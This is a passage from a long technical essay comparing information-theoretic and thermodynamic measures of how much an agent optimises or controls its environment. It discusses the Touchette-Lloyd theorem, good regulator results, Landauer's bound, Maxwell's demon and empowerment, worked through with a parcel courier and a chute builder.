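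Treating the building's layout as part of the state doesn't let us count the builder's knowledge either. Suppose the builder might be in any of 16 buildings, and each needs a different chute. A builder who always installs the matching chute uses 4 bits of information about the layout and removes 3 bits of entropy about the parcel. But a blind builder who always installs the same chute also removes 3 bits when starting in the one building where that chute fits. B allows for that start, so B is 3 bits, and we again can't use the theorem to show that the builder used any information.

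Treating the ten days of deliveries as one long step makes the problem worse. An action is then a plan for all ten days, and even a blind courier can follow the plan "install a chute, then wait", which removes 27 bits, 3 for each of the last nine days. The carrier removes 30 bits by hand. Fetching ten parcels by hand takes at least 24.6 bits of information, but the theorem can certify at most 3. It certifies so little because a lasting improvement was possible, even though the carrier never made one.

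*Proof Explained* lists four extensions as open problems, and two of them bear on these difficulties. One would cover policies that model the environment's dynamics as well as its state, and the other environments in which an agent has to remember earlier states to act well.

### Repeated feedback

Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, work out how much entropy an agent removes by using information over many steps. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the states in which the agent acts, and A₁, A₂ and so on are its actions, the total over M steps is

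Σ I(A_k; X_k | A₁, …, A_(k−1)), summed over k from 1 to M.

Each term counts only what the latest action reveals about the current state beyond what earlier actions revealed. If ten parcels start in independent random rooms and each of the carrier's trips reveals the parcel's room, the total is 30 bits. If a sender makes the same mistake every day, so that every parcel starts in the same unknown room, the first trip reveals 3 bits and the other nine add nothing. Adding up the mutual information for each day would give 30 bits in both cases.

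When the state and the agent's past actions fully determine its next action, the total is the entropy of its record of actions. Errors reduce the total. For example, if an on/off controller does the opposite of what its rule requires in 10% of steps, Cao and Feito's formula subtracts 0.47 bits per step from the entropy of its actions. If those actions look like fair coin tosses, their entropy is 1 bit per step, so 0.53 bits remain, the same as for the faulty sensor.

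Touchette and Lloyd give their own theorem a similar form for repeated control, in which every quantity is conditional on the earlier actions. They need this because even a blind agent's past actions affect the present state. For example, if a courier moves a parcel to the right room without ever looking, the courier's past actions are still correlated with the parcel's location.

These results cover environments that change over time, but the builder still gets no credit for the chute under them. From day 2 the builder does nothing, whatever happens to the parcels, so its actions carry no information about them and Cao and Feito's sum stays at zero. In the conditional version of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, blind control removes 3 bits on each of those days. This version, like the updated baseline in the ten-day scores, treats the chute as part of the builder's circumstances.

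### Low entropy without success

The theorem gives the same 2 bits for a courier who takes every parcel to the same wrong room, because the entropy falls just as far. A commenter on the forum post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection about regulators in general, saying that minimising a quantity's entropy keeps it in a narrow range, but that range may be the wrong one. The post's author agrees that low entropy isn't sufficient for achieving a goal, but thinks it is often necessary. If a room's temperature is equally likely to be anything from −25°C to 75°C, the average is a pleasant 25°C, but a better thermostat would keep the temperature close to 25°C.

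Wentworth's conversion of utilities into probabilities separates the two requirements. Given a utility function u, we construct a target distribution m in which the probability of an outcome x is proportional to 2^(αu(x)), for some positive number α. An efficient code for m gives short descriptions to the outcomes with high utility. If p is the distribution that the agent brings about, the average length of a description is

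H(p) + D(p‖m).

Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising this sum. The agent has to make the outcome predictable, which lowers the first term, and also make the distribution of outcomes resemble the target, which lowers the second.

Let the right room have a utility of 1 and the others 0, and let α be 3. The target distribution then gives the right room a probability of 8/15 and each wrong room 1/15.

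| What happens to the parcel | Entropy | Divergence from target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to chance | 3 bits | 0.53 bits | 3.53 bits |
| Always the same wrong room | 0 bits | 3.91 bits | 3.91 bits |
| Always the right room | 0 bits | 0.91 bits | 0.91 bits |

Taking the parcel to the same wrong room every time removes all the entropy but gives a worse total than leaving it to chance. The divergence is higher for the perfect courier than for chance, so it doesn't measure success either. With α at 10, the order would be reversed, with 5.76 bits for chance and 0.01 bits for the perfect courier. The agent's preferences don't determine α, so only the total shows which outcome distribution the agent prefers.

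How much entropy an agent has to remove depends on how demanding its goal is. If all states are equally likely and three quarters of them satisfy the goal, the agent can succeed by removing 0.42 bits.

### Closeness to a goal

Replacing entropy with expected utility in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem doesn't give a useful result. If B becomes the largest gain in expected utility that a blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution, no sighted policy can exceed it. For example, a blind courier who goes to room 5 gains as much as possible when the parcel is certain to start there. That starting distribution doesn't help a blind policy reduce entropy, because a parcel that is certain to start in room 5 has no entropy to remove.

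A theorem from August 2026 avoids the problem by measuring how close the outcomes come to a goal distribution, g. For each starting state, we take the KL divergence D(g‖p), where p is now the distribution of outcomes when the agent starts in that state. The policy's loss, L, is the average of these divergences over the starting states. If the goal is certain success, the reverse divergence, D(p‖g), would be infinite for any policy that ever failed. The theorem has the form

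L(blind) − L(policy) ≤ I(X;A) + C,

where L(blind) is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve from the same starting distribution, and C is a correction that vanishes when the policy reaches the goal distribution exactly.

The proof compares the policy with a version that takes each action as often overall, but independently of the state. By a standard inequality, the outcomes of the two versions can't diverge more than their actions do, and their actions diverge by I(X;A) on average. The correction is needed because the loss weights each outcome by its probability under the goal, while the inequality weights it by how often the policy produces it.

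For example, suppose it rains half the time. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it's raining or without one when it's dry. A blind agent can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, so its loss is 1 bit. An agent that looks at the weather and succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of 0.014 bits.

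The Touchette-Lloyd theorem shows nothing about the agent that looks, because a blind policy removes more entropy. The two final states are success and failure. An agent that always stays at home fails every time, so its final state is completely predictable and this blind policy removes the whole 1 bit of entropy in the weather. The agent that looks occasionally fails, so it removes only 0.92 bits.

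With the new theorem, the difference in loss is 0.986 bits, which is evidence that the agent looked. However, this difference can exceed the information in the agent's actions. If the agent's rare mistakes are taking the umbrella on a dry day or leaving it behind on a wet one, its actions carry only 0.919 bits about the weather, so C must be at least 0.067 bits for the inequality to hold.

The new theorem also gives a tighter bound than the old one in the parcel example. A courier who puts the parcel in the right room every time meets the goal with no loss, so C is 0. The best blind courier picks one of the seven wrong rooms at random and has a loss of (7/8) × log₂ 7, or 2.46 bits. The new theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 2.46 bits on the courier's information, which is exactly the minimum the courier needs. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives a lower bound of only 2 bits. The blind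 loss is also easier to find than B, because an iterative procedure that begins with a uniformly random policy converges to it without searching through other starting distributions.

But once there is a chute, a courier who does nothing also has no loss. The new theorem then certifies no information either, and it leaves out the knowledge that went into building the chute.

### Does optimisation require a model?

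Most people expect a model of the world to include more than information about the state, because a model should also let an agent predict what its actions will do. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, claim to prove from a regulator's success alone that it needs a model. In their setup, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome, and the best regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. According to their theorem, the simplest such regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

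The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy. A regulator that has already reached the minimum entropy therefore can't be randomising in this way. At most, it randomises between actions that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator picks one of them.

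Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than their paper's title suggests. They call the regulator a model because its action is a function of the system's state, but doing nothing in every state is also such a function. In the building with the chute, doing nothing is optimal and as simple as a policy can be, so a courier who does nothing counts as a model of the building. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes Wentworth's judgement that the claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them.

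Conant and Ashby say that if the frequencies of the states shift slowly, the best regulator is still a model, but one that varies with time. In their analysis, though, the rule that turns states and actions into outcomes stays the same throughout, whereas the builder changed that rule.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to a regulator that sees only part of its environment. The simplest optimal regulator then responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the system's state. It acts as if it had calculated those probabilities and then discarded the observation. This is closer to the usual idea of a model, but the post notes that the theorem is about behaviour and doesn't imply any particular internal structure. A lookup table could behave the same way.

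Thermostats are a common counterexample because, as a commenter on the post observes, they keep a room at the chosen temperature without modelling or learning anything. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many artificial systems do their tasks with no apparent model, but show that an observer can interpret any agent that can perform a regulation task in model-like terms. This reconciles the theorem with thermostats, but the model then depends partly on how someone describes the agent.

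In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. They prove that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. A chute would not meet their condition, because it serves only one goal. A builder who could install chutes to any room on request would come closer.

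Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy that is optimal for a single goal reveals about the environment's law. The observer starts by treating every possible law, meaning every possible set of transition probabilities, as equally likely. If the environment has n states and m possible actions in each state, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the law.

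The calculation depends on a symmetry between policies. There are m^n policies, each assigning one action to each state. If one policy is best under one law, we can swap the effects of some actions to get another law under which a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n. The result holds for any reward that varies between states, whether the agent maximises the total over a fixed period, the discounted total or the long-run average.

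When the states are eight rooms with eight actions in each, the optimal policy gives 24 bits of information about the law. The courier also scored 24 bits against random policies, because both figures come from picking out one policy among 8^8. Those 24 bits are a small part of the whole law, which takes 448 independent probabilities to specify.

Harwood and colleagues note that the Touchette-Lloyd theorem covers only entropy reduction over a single step. Their result fills two of the theorem's gaps, since it concerns the law itself and rewards over many steps. But some of the information comes from being told that the policy is optimal. A policy chosen at random has one chance in m^n of being optimal, and anyone who learned that it was optimal would gain just as many bits about the law, even though the agent had only been lucky.

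The result also assumes that the optimal policy is almost always unique. The observer's starting assumptions give zero probability to environments with several optimal policies. But a building with a working chute is such an environment, because every action that doesn't interfere with the chute is equally good. After the builder's change, the observer may learn very little about the law from an optimal policy.

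We can also test whether an agent knows the law by taking away some of its actions. Suppose an agent can always solve a Rubik's cube within N moves, and we stop it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so an agent that understood the cube could still solve it within 3N moves. If it gets stuck, it understood less than its earlier record suggested. We could similarly test the builder by taking away the tools it used for the first chute. A builder that understands how parcels move should find another way to get them to the right room, while one that has memorised a single design would not.

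## Can thermodynamics supply the measure?

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem concerns Shannon entropy, which depends on the probabilities an observer assigns. Physical entropy may seem a firmer basis for measuring agents, because the second law of thermodynamics limits how any agent can change it, regardless of goal.

### Why a local fall in entropy has a cost

Physical entropy reflects how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Physicists usually measure it in joules per kelvin, and one bit corresponds to k_B ln 2, or about 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. According to *Information Equation of State* (2007), Shannon entropy and physical entropy are equivalent only when they count the same things. The Shannon entropy of a computer memory covers only its logic states, while its physical entropy covers every atom and electron. Similarly, it takes 3 bits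 to specify which of eight rooms the parcel is in, but warming a one-kilogram parcel by a thousandth of a degree changes its physical entropy by about 10^20 times as much.

The second law states that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains why tidying one part of a system raises entropy elsewhere. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so they never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. If a parcel that could have been in any of eight rooms always ends up in one, the information about where it started must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, as heat.

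Rolf Landauer applied this reasoning to computers in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. If both values were equally likely, the bit loses 1 bit of entropy, and surroundings at temperature T must take up heat of at least

k_B T ln 2,

which is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at 300 K, a warm room. *Three types of Landauer's erasure principle* (2020) objects that many derivations of this bound simply equate Shannon entropy with physical entropy. The objection is fair, but the bound doesn't depend on that shortcut. *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020), a review, notes that it also follows from a more modern formulation of the second law.

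The bound applies to erasing information, which computing doesn't always require. Copying a bit into blank memory is reversible, and so is clearing one of two copies known to be identical. Bennett explains that any deterministic computation can be done in reversible steps, as long as the computer keeps a copy of the input. There is therefore no minimum amount of heat that a given amount of computation must produce.

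### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules of a gas and opens and closes a door between two chambers so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber warms and the other cools, apparently without any work, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

Leo Szilard's version of the demon acts on a single molecule. The demon puts a partition in the middle of a box, observes which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. Each cycle turns up to k_B T ln 2 of heat into work. But the demon's memory then holds a random bit, "left" or "right", and resetting it takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, which cancels the gain.

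The philosophers John Earman and John Norton proposed a demon that seems to avoid releasing the heat that comes from erasing its memory. It follows one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The right-hand routine ends by changing the memory from a known "right" to "left", which is reversible by itself. Bennett replies that both routines then return to the same first instruction, so two different states merge into one, which releases as much heat as erasing the bit. He finds more merit in their objection that Landauer's principle can't independently explain the demon's failure because it already depends on the second law. Bennett accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of that law, but thinks it still helps to explain what cancels the demon's gain.

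As its title indicates, *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy increase to measurement rather than erasure. On either view, the demon makes no net gain over a full cycle.

### What Landauer's bound leaves out

Taking a parcel from one of eight equally likely rooms to the right one removes 3 bits, so the bound requires at least 8.6 × 10^(−21) joules of heat, regardless of the parcel's weight, the distance or any stairs. Lifting a one-kilogram parcel onto a shelf a metre higher takes about 10 joules, some 10^21 times as much.

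The bound also doesn't distinguish the builder of the chute from the carrier. Like the carrier, the chute brings parcels from eight possible places to one room, so at least 3 bits of entropy still pass into the surroundings every day, as heat from friction. This minimum doesn't depend on whether a person or a chute moves the parcel, or on who installed the chute.

In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023) call the bound "almost useless" even for computers. A machine can reach it only if its designers can use any physical process. Real computers have to finish in a limited time, follow a clock and work with separate parts, all of which increases the energy they need. For example, two identical copies of a random bit have only 1 bit of entropy in total, but two devices that each erase one copy independently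 produce at least 2 bits' worth of heat.

Wolpert and colleagues report that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, use energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound, while artificial computers exceed it by many orders of magnitude. A computer that keeps returning to the same statistical state has no net change in entropy, so its bound is zero. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) therefore treats the Landauer cost of fitting a line to data as only a lower limit, and considers one further cost separately. We can't learn much about how capable an agent is from a lower limit on heat that is so far below actual energy use.

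### Making rare histories more likely

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, measures changes in probability instead of heat. The baseline is a passive path law, P₀, which gives the probability of each possible history without the agent's influence. The agent's presence produces a different path law, P. The analyst chooses a set V of histories that are valid but rare, with a total probability of δ under the passive law. The agent's score is the proportional rise in their probability:

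I = (P(V) − δ) / δ.

What counts as valid depends on the field. It might mean that a history is physically possible, an organism stays alive, or a sentence makes sense. Without this condition, a source of random noise could score well, since it also produces improbable results.

If V contains only delivery to the right room and δ is 1/8, a perfect courier scores 7, one who succeeds half the time scores 3, and a blind one scores 0. If valid histories have a utility of 1 and all others 0, the score is the gain in expected utility divided by δ, which makes it one case of the formula that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel derived from their six desiderata. For the perfect courier, log₂(I + 1) is 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's optimisation power. The definition includes neither heat nor temperature, and physics affects the score only through the choice of passive law.

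Chattopadhyay also argues that a high score requires self-simulation, meaning a model of the world that includes the agent and its possible actions. The supporting theorem concerns probabilities inside this simulation. Let Φ be the share of V's passive probability that belongs to histories the simulation correctly identifies as targets. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent's policy multiplies the probability of an identified history in V by at most α.
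- The policy doesn't raise the probability of any history in V that the simulation has missed.

The probability of V under the policy is then at most αδΦ + δ(1 − Φ), which gives

I ≤ (α − 1)Φ.

If α is 8 and the simulation identifies half of V, the score can't exceed 3.5. A second theorem shows nearly the converse, that a simulation which identifies almost all of V and contains an effective policy can come close to the highest score its actions allow.

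The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, because it rules out success that the agent didn't foresee. A chute raises the probability of correct deliveries without identifying any of them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also applies only to the score inside the simulation, which it limits, so a high score in the real world doesn't prove that the system simulates itself unless the same assumptions hold there.

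### Demons, fridges and GPT-5

Chattopadhyay calculates a score for a demon that lowers the entropy of a gas by 10^(−19) joules per kelvin. The fluctuation theorem, a standard result in statistical physics, implies that the gas would do this by itself with a probability of about e^(−ΔS/k_B), where ΔS is the size of the decrease. Here ΔS/k_B is about 7,243, so the probability is about 10^(−3146), and a demon that always succeeds scores about 10^3146. By Landauer's bound, compensating for this decrease at 300 K requires as little as 3 × 10^(−17) joules. Chattopadhyay describes the score as idealised, before accounting for measurement, memory, control and erasure.

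The same calculation gives an ordinary fridge a far higher score. If a litre of water cooled from 20°C to 4°C by itself, releasing its heat into the kitchen, total entropy would fall by about 6.5 joules per kelvin. A fridge that reliably cools the water therefore scores about 10^(2 × 10^23), while Chattopadhyay's demon that sorts a cubic millimetre of air scores at most about 10^(2 × 10^15). The fridge's score comes from its motor and the number of molecules in the water, so in cases like this the measure reflects physical leverage more than intelligence.

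Chattopadhyay puts controllers, writers and demons on a single scale, where human writers score far below demons that sort large numbers of molecules. One could reply that scores are comparable only when they use the same passive law and valid set, but that would mean giving up the single scale.

For writing, the passive law is a random choice from 5 × 10^21 interpretable English sentences of about 3 to 20 words. The valid set contains the sentences of exceptional quality, which Chattopadhyay estimates at 10 million, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each, so δ is 2 × 10^(−15). If an expert human writer produces a sentence in this set almost every time, as Chattopadhyay assumes, the score is 5 × 10^14.

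The score for GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, depends on how unpredictable its prose is. Chattopadhyay estimates that unpredictability averages 0.77 bits per character in 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, and 0.74 in 197 long texts by GPT-5. The difference is 3 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, so Chattopadhyay gives GPT-5 one eighth of the human writer's chance of producing an exceptional sentence, and a score of 6.25 × 10^13.

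We can learn very little from these figures about the quality of anyone's writing, because nobody judged any sentences. The human score is a ratio of two estimated counts, one of all possible sentences and the other based on good sentences already in books, although surely many more good sentences are possible. Unpredictability is also a poor substitute for quality. Typing letters and spaces at random produces about 4.75 bits per character, so by the same formula a random typist would be 2^398 times as likely as the expert to write an exceptional sentence. The formula has a correction term for errors in this approximation, but Chattopadhyay sets it to zero.

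Chattopadhyay also describes a better test, in which a trained classifier, a proof checker or a set of software tests would decide which outputs are valid. This test would at least measure success at a stated task.

### Scoring the builder's whole history

A path law covers whole histories, so an agent can get credit for lasting changes under this measure. We can apply it to the three couriers, using the original building to define the passive law. In the first case, V is the set of all ten-day histories with at least nine deliveries. In the second, V is the set of all twenty-day histories with at least nineteen deliveries, and we remove the couriers on day 11.

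| | Score for ten days | Chance of nineteen deliveries in twenty days | Score for twenty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 1.5 × 10^7 | 6.6 × 10^(−8) | 5.4 × 10^8 |
| Builder | 1.5 × 10^7 | 1 | 8.2 × 10^15 |
| Saboteur | 1.5 × 10^7 | 8.5 × 10^(−22) | just above −1 |

The twenty-day scores rank the couriers sensibly, and the builder gets full credit for the chute. But the carrier's score is hard to interpret. The carrier has only about one chance in 15 million of reaching the target, yet its score looks enormous because reaching the target was even less likely under the passive law.

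The result also depends on the analyst's choices. If the passive law starts on day 2 and includes the chute, the builder scores 0. If the valid set covers only the first ten days, all three couriers tie. They also tie, with a score of 7, if the observer's resolution is too coarse to record anything except where the tenth parcel ends up. Chattopadhyay accepts that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the score, but regards these choices as conditions for a meaningful measurement and "not defects of the framework". That is reasonable for a single comparison with stated conditions, but it doesn't support the paper's claim to measure intelligence on a universal scale.

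### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two quantities that do include energy. The first, thermodynamic epiplexity per joule, measures learning:

I(W′; Z | W) / E.

W and W′ are the agent's internal states before and after learning, Z specifies which environment the agent is in, and E is the energy used. The numerator is the number of bits the agent has newly learned about its environment. The second quantity, empowerment per joule, measures control. It is the most information the agent's actions could transmit to its later observations, divided by the energy those actions take.

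The first quantity includes some of the knowledge that the Touchette-Lloyd theorem leaves out. A builder who learns which of 16 equally likely buildings it is in gains 4 bits. The chute adds nothing, because it is outside the builder's internal state. If Z describes the original building, what the builder learned about it still counts after the chute has changed the layout.

Energy figures depend on what one includes, so Takahashi and Hayashi require an explicit accounting boundary. The energy used inside it equals the heat released plus any increase in internal energy, energy stored for later and useful work delivered outside. The boundary must also include the energy needed to prepare blank memory.

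Takahashi and Hayashi assume a closed boundary and an agent whose physical entropy is the same at the end of each episode. They derive a limit of 1/(k_B T ln 2) bits per joule of heat, or about 3.5 × 10^20 at 300 K. To do this, they combine a known thermodynamic limit on learning from data with the fact that an agent can't learn more about its environment than about the data it receives. There is no such limit if blank memory arrives from outside and the heat needed to blank it isn't counted. The agent can then copy information into the memory reversibly, producing as little heat as we like if it works slowly enough. For this reason, Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend reporting bits per second.

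Takahashi and Hayashi's example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Since Z is unknown for ordinary text, they measure compression instead. The smaller model uses 3.44 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), and the larger one uses 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Its training took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. With a test text ten times as long, the same two models would give about 1 bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the result depends on conventions such as the length of the text, and they describe their framework as an efficiency report, not a universal intelligence score.

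*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) also measures efficiency. It divides an agent's power consumption by its score on a set of weighted tasks, so calculating the ratio requires an existing measure of intelligence. To derive a minimum for the ratio, Perrier assumes that the score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations. Reversible computing casts doubt on this assumption, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the approach applies.

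A follow-up, Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, is more useful for persistent change. It considers reusable computational structures, such as trained weights, that cost energy to create but save energy each time they are used. The number of uses needed to break even is

energy to create ÷ (energy saved per use − energy to restore it after each use).

The same arithmetic applies to the chute. If installing it takes 1,800 joules and it saves 90 joules per parcel, it has saved as much energy as installing it used after 20 parcels. If repairs take 40 joules per parcel, this takes 36 parcels, and if they take 90 or more, the chute never recovers that energy.

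Perrier proves, for an idealised search, that how much work a structure saves depends on how much information it contains about the class of tasks. Cutting the work by a factor of 1,000 requires about 10 bits, give or take a constant. A table of stored answers doesn't qualify as such a structure, because its advantage disappears as new tasks arrive. This is a good account of when a lasting improvement is worth the energy it takes. But it compares systems that do equally well on the tasks, so it can't show which one is more capable.

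### When an agent's output becomes its input

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, ask how much work an agent can extract from its environment by processing information. In each round, the agent receives a symbol stored in a physical system, replaces it with another symbol and passes the system back. A system in a predictable state can do work as it becomes random, as the single molecule does when it expands into the whole box. The long-run limit on the work per round, in units of k_B T ln 2, is the average of

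H(A|M) − H(S|M),

where S is the incoming symbol, A is the outgoing symbol and M is the agent's memory. The environment's work capacity is the highest rate that any agent with a finite memory can achieve or approach.

Suppose first that the environment ignores the agent's output. It sends 0s and 1s. A 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. An agent without memory can extract about 0.08 units per round, and one that remembers the last symbol can extract 1/3. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in all environments of this type, the most efficient agents predict their inputs as well as their memory allows, produce completely random outputs, and keep no memory of those outputs.

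This changes once outputs affect later inputs. In one of their examples, the next input is always 0 after an output of 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after an output of 1. The table compares three agents.

| Agent | Output entropy, given memory | Input entropy, given memory | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 0 half the time and forgets | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Sends 0 about 71% of the time and forgets | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
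| Sends 0 about 71% of the time and remembers | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

Remembering the output makes the next input easier to predict, but the output is then no longer random relative to the agent's memory, so the agent loses more than it gains. The second agent achieves the full work capacity of 0.27. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in this environment no agent can be both maximally predictive and maximally efficient, whatever the size of its memory. The conflict doesn't arise in every environment with feedback. In another of their examples, a parameter sets how strongly outputs influence inputs, and when that influence is complete, the best predictors are also the most efficient.

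Their environments can have memory, so one output can affect all later inputs, as a persistent change does. If the environment returns each output as the next input, the work capacity is zero, because any order the agent puts in takes as much work to create as it later yields. The agent therefore can't gain net work by creating a favourable condition and then exploiting it.

But work capacity is a property of the environment, and an agent's work rate measures how well it harvests energy. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research, and suggest representing rewards as predictable inputs, so that an agent seeking work would also seek rewards. Without such an addition, the work rate can rank agents in the wrong order. If we treat a parcel's location as the symbol, a courier who takes parcels from eight equally likely rooms to the right one has a work rate of −3, while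 a vandal who finds every parcel in the right room and scatters them at random has a work rate of +3.

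## Can the power to change an environment be measured without knowing the goal?

One way to measure an agent's power without knowing its goal is to count what it could do instead of judging what it does. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings, whatever it wants. The paper gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

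### Actions as messages

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent's empowerment is the most information that a sequence of n actions could carry to its own sensors n steps later:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S) over all ways of choosing the actions.

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and S is the sensor reading after the last one.

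Information theorists call this kind of maximum a channel capacity. A channel, such as a telephone line, carries a sender's message to a receiver, possibly with errors, and its capacity is the most information it can carry reliably. Here the agent is the sender, its sensors at a later time are the receiver, and the environment is the channel. The environment law fixes the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the sequence, so it does not depend on the agent's actual policy.

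In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to one reading. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. That entropy is highest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, which makes empowerment log₂ of their number. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero.

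Noise lowers the capacity. A switch that does the opposite of what you want 10% of the time still has two outcomes, but its capacity is only 0.53 bits. Repairing it so that it fails only 1% of the time raises the capacity to 0.92 bits. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated ring-shaped world, where skills that reduce slipping and noise raise an agent's two-step empowerment. The paper describes this as a change in the law the agent acts under.

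### Taking down the walls

An agent on an open floor of square cells can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step, and its sensor reports its position. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 cells. Its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Picking both actions at random would give only 3.54 bits of mutual information, because five of the 25 sequences leave the agent where it started. To get 3.70 bits, the agent has to choose its sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

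In a corridor one cell wide, the agent can reach only 5 cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. If it removes the walls and the floor is open on both sides, this rises by 1.38 bits. The gain depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which we measure empowerment.

| Steps | Cells in the corridor | Cells on open floor | Gain from removing the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.74 bits |
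| 2 | 5 | 13 | 1.38 bits |
| 5 | 11 | 61 | 2.47 bits |
| 10 | 21 | 221 | 3.40 bits |

A single reading before the work starts misses this gain. If taking down a wall needs ten steps, the two-step reading in the corridor is 2.32 bits whether the walls are plaster or solid rock. A twelve-step reading would count some cells beyond a plaster wall even if the agent never touched the wall. To measure what the agent changed, we need readings from before and after the work, with the same horizon and sensors.

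Even then, an agent that walks out of the corridor into a large hall gains the same 1.38 bits without altering anything. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) distinguish changing the environment from moving within it by imagining a second agent placed there. A second agent in the corridor benefits if the walls are gone, but not if the first agent has only walked away.

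We can also test for lasting influence by measuring the result some time after the action. Suppose the builder could have run the chute to any of the eight rooms. Its choice on day 1 would decide where the parcel lands on day 20, so its day-1 actions have a capacity of 3 bits over that result. The carrier can also take its first parcel to any of eight rooms, but that choice doesn't affect where the day-20 parcel lands, so the capacity is zero. This comparison distinguishes the chute from a delivery by hand without ranking the rooms.

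### Sensors and starting points

Klyubin and colleagues add a box to the open floor to show how much empowerment depends on the agent's sensors. Far from the box, the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If the box can't move, empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate result. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can move the box just as far.

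Measuring an agent's influence at its sensors also counts influence that never reaches the world. An agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box can give itself any observation, so its empowerment over its observations is as high as the sensor allows. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) therefore defines a narrower quantity that counts only influence passing through a change in the environment's state. An outside observer can avoid both problems by measuring influence on the state of the world instead, but then has to decide which parts of the world to include.

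Empowerment also depends on the starting point. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits in the most cut-off cells to 6.41 bits, or 85 reachable cells, in the best connected. But if an agent on an infinite floor has no idea where it starts, knowing its actions doesn't help it predict what its position sensor will show, so the empowerment it can calculate for itself is zero.

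### Options and achievements

An agent that only walks straight ahead has the same empowerment as one that explores the whole floor. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore treat empowerment as a property of an agent's body and surroundings, not as a score for the program that controls it. This makes it a measure of opportunity. It also leaves out the energy that actions use, as Chen and Prokopenko (2024) note in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, so it can overstate that opportunity.

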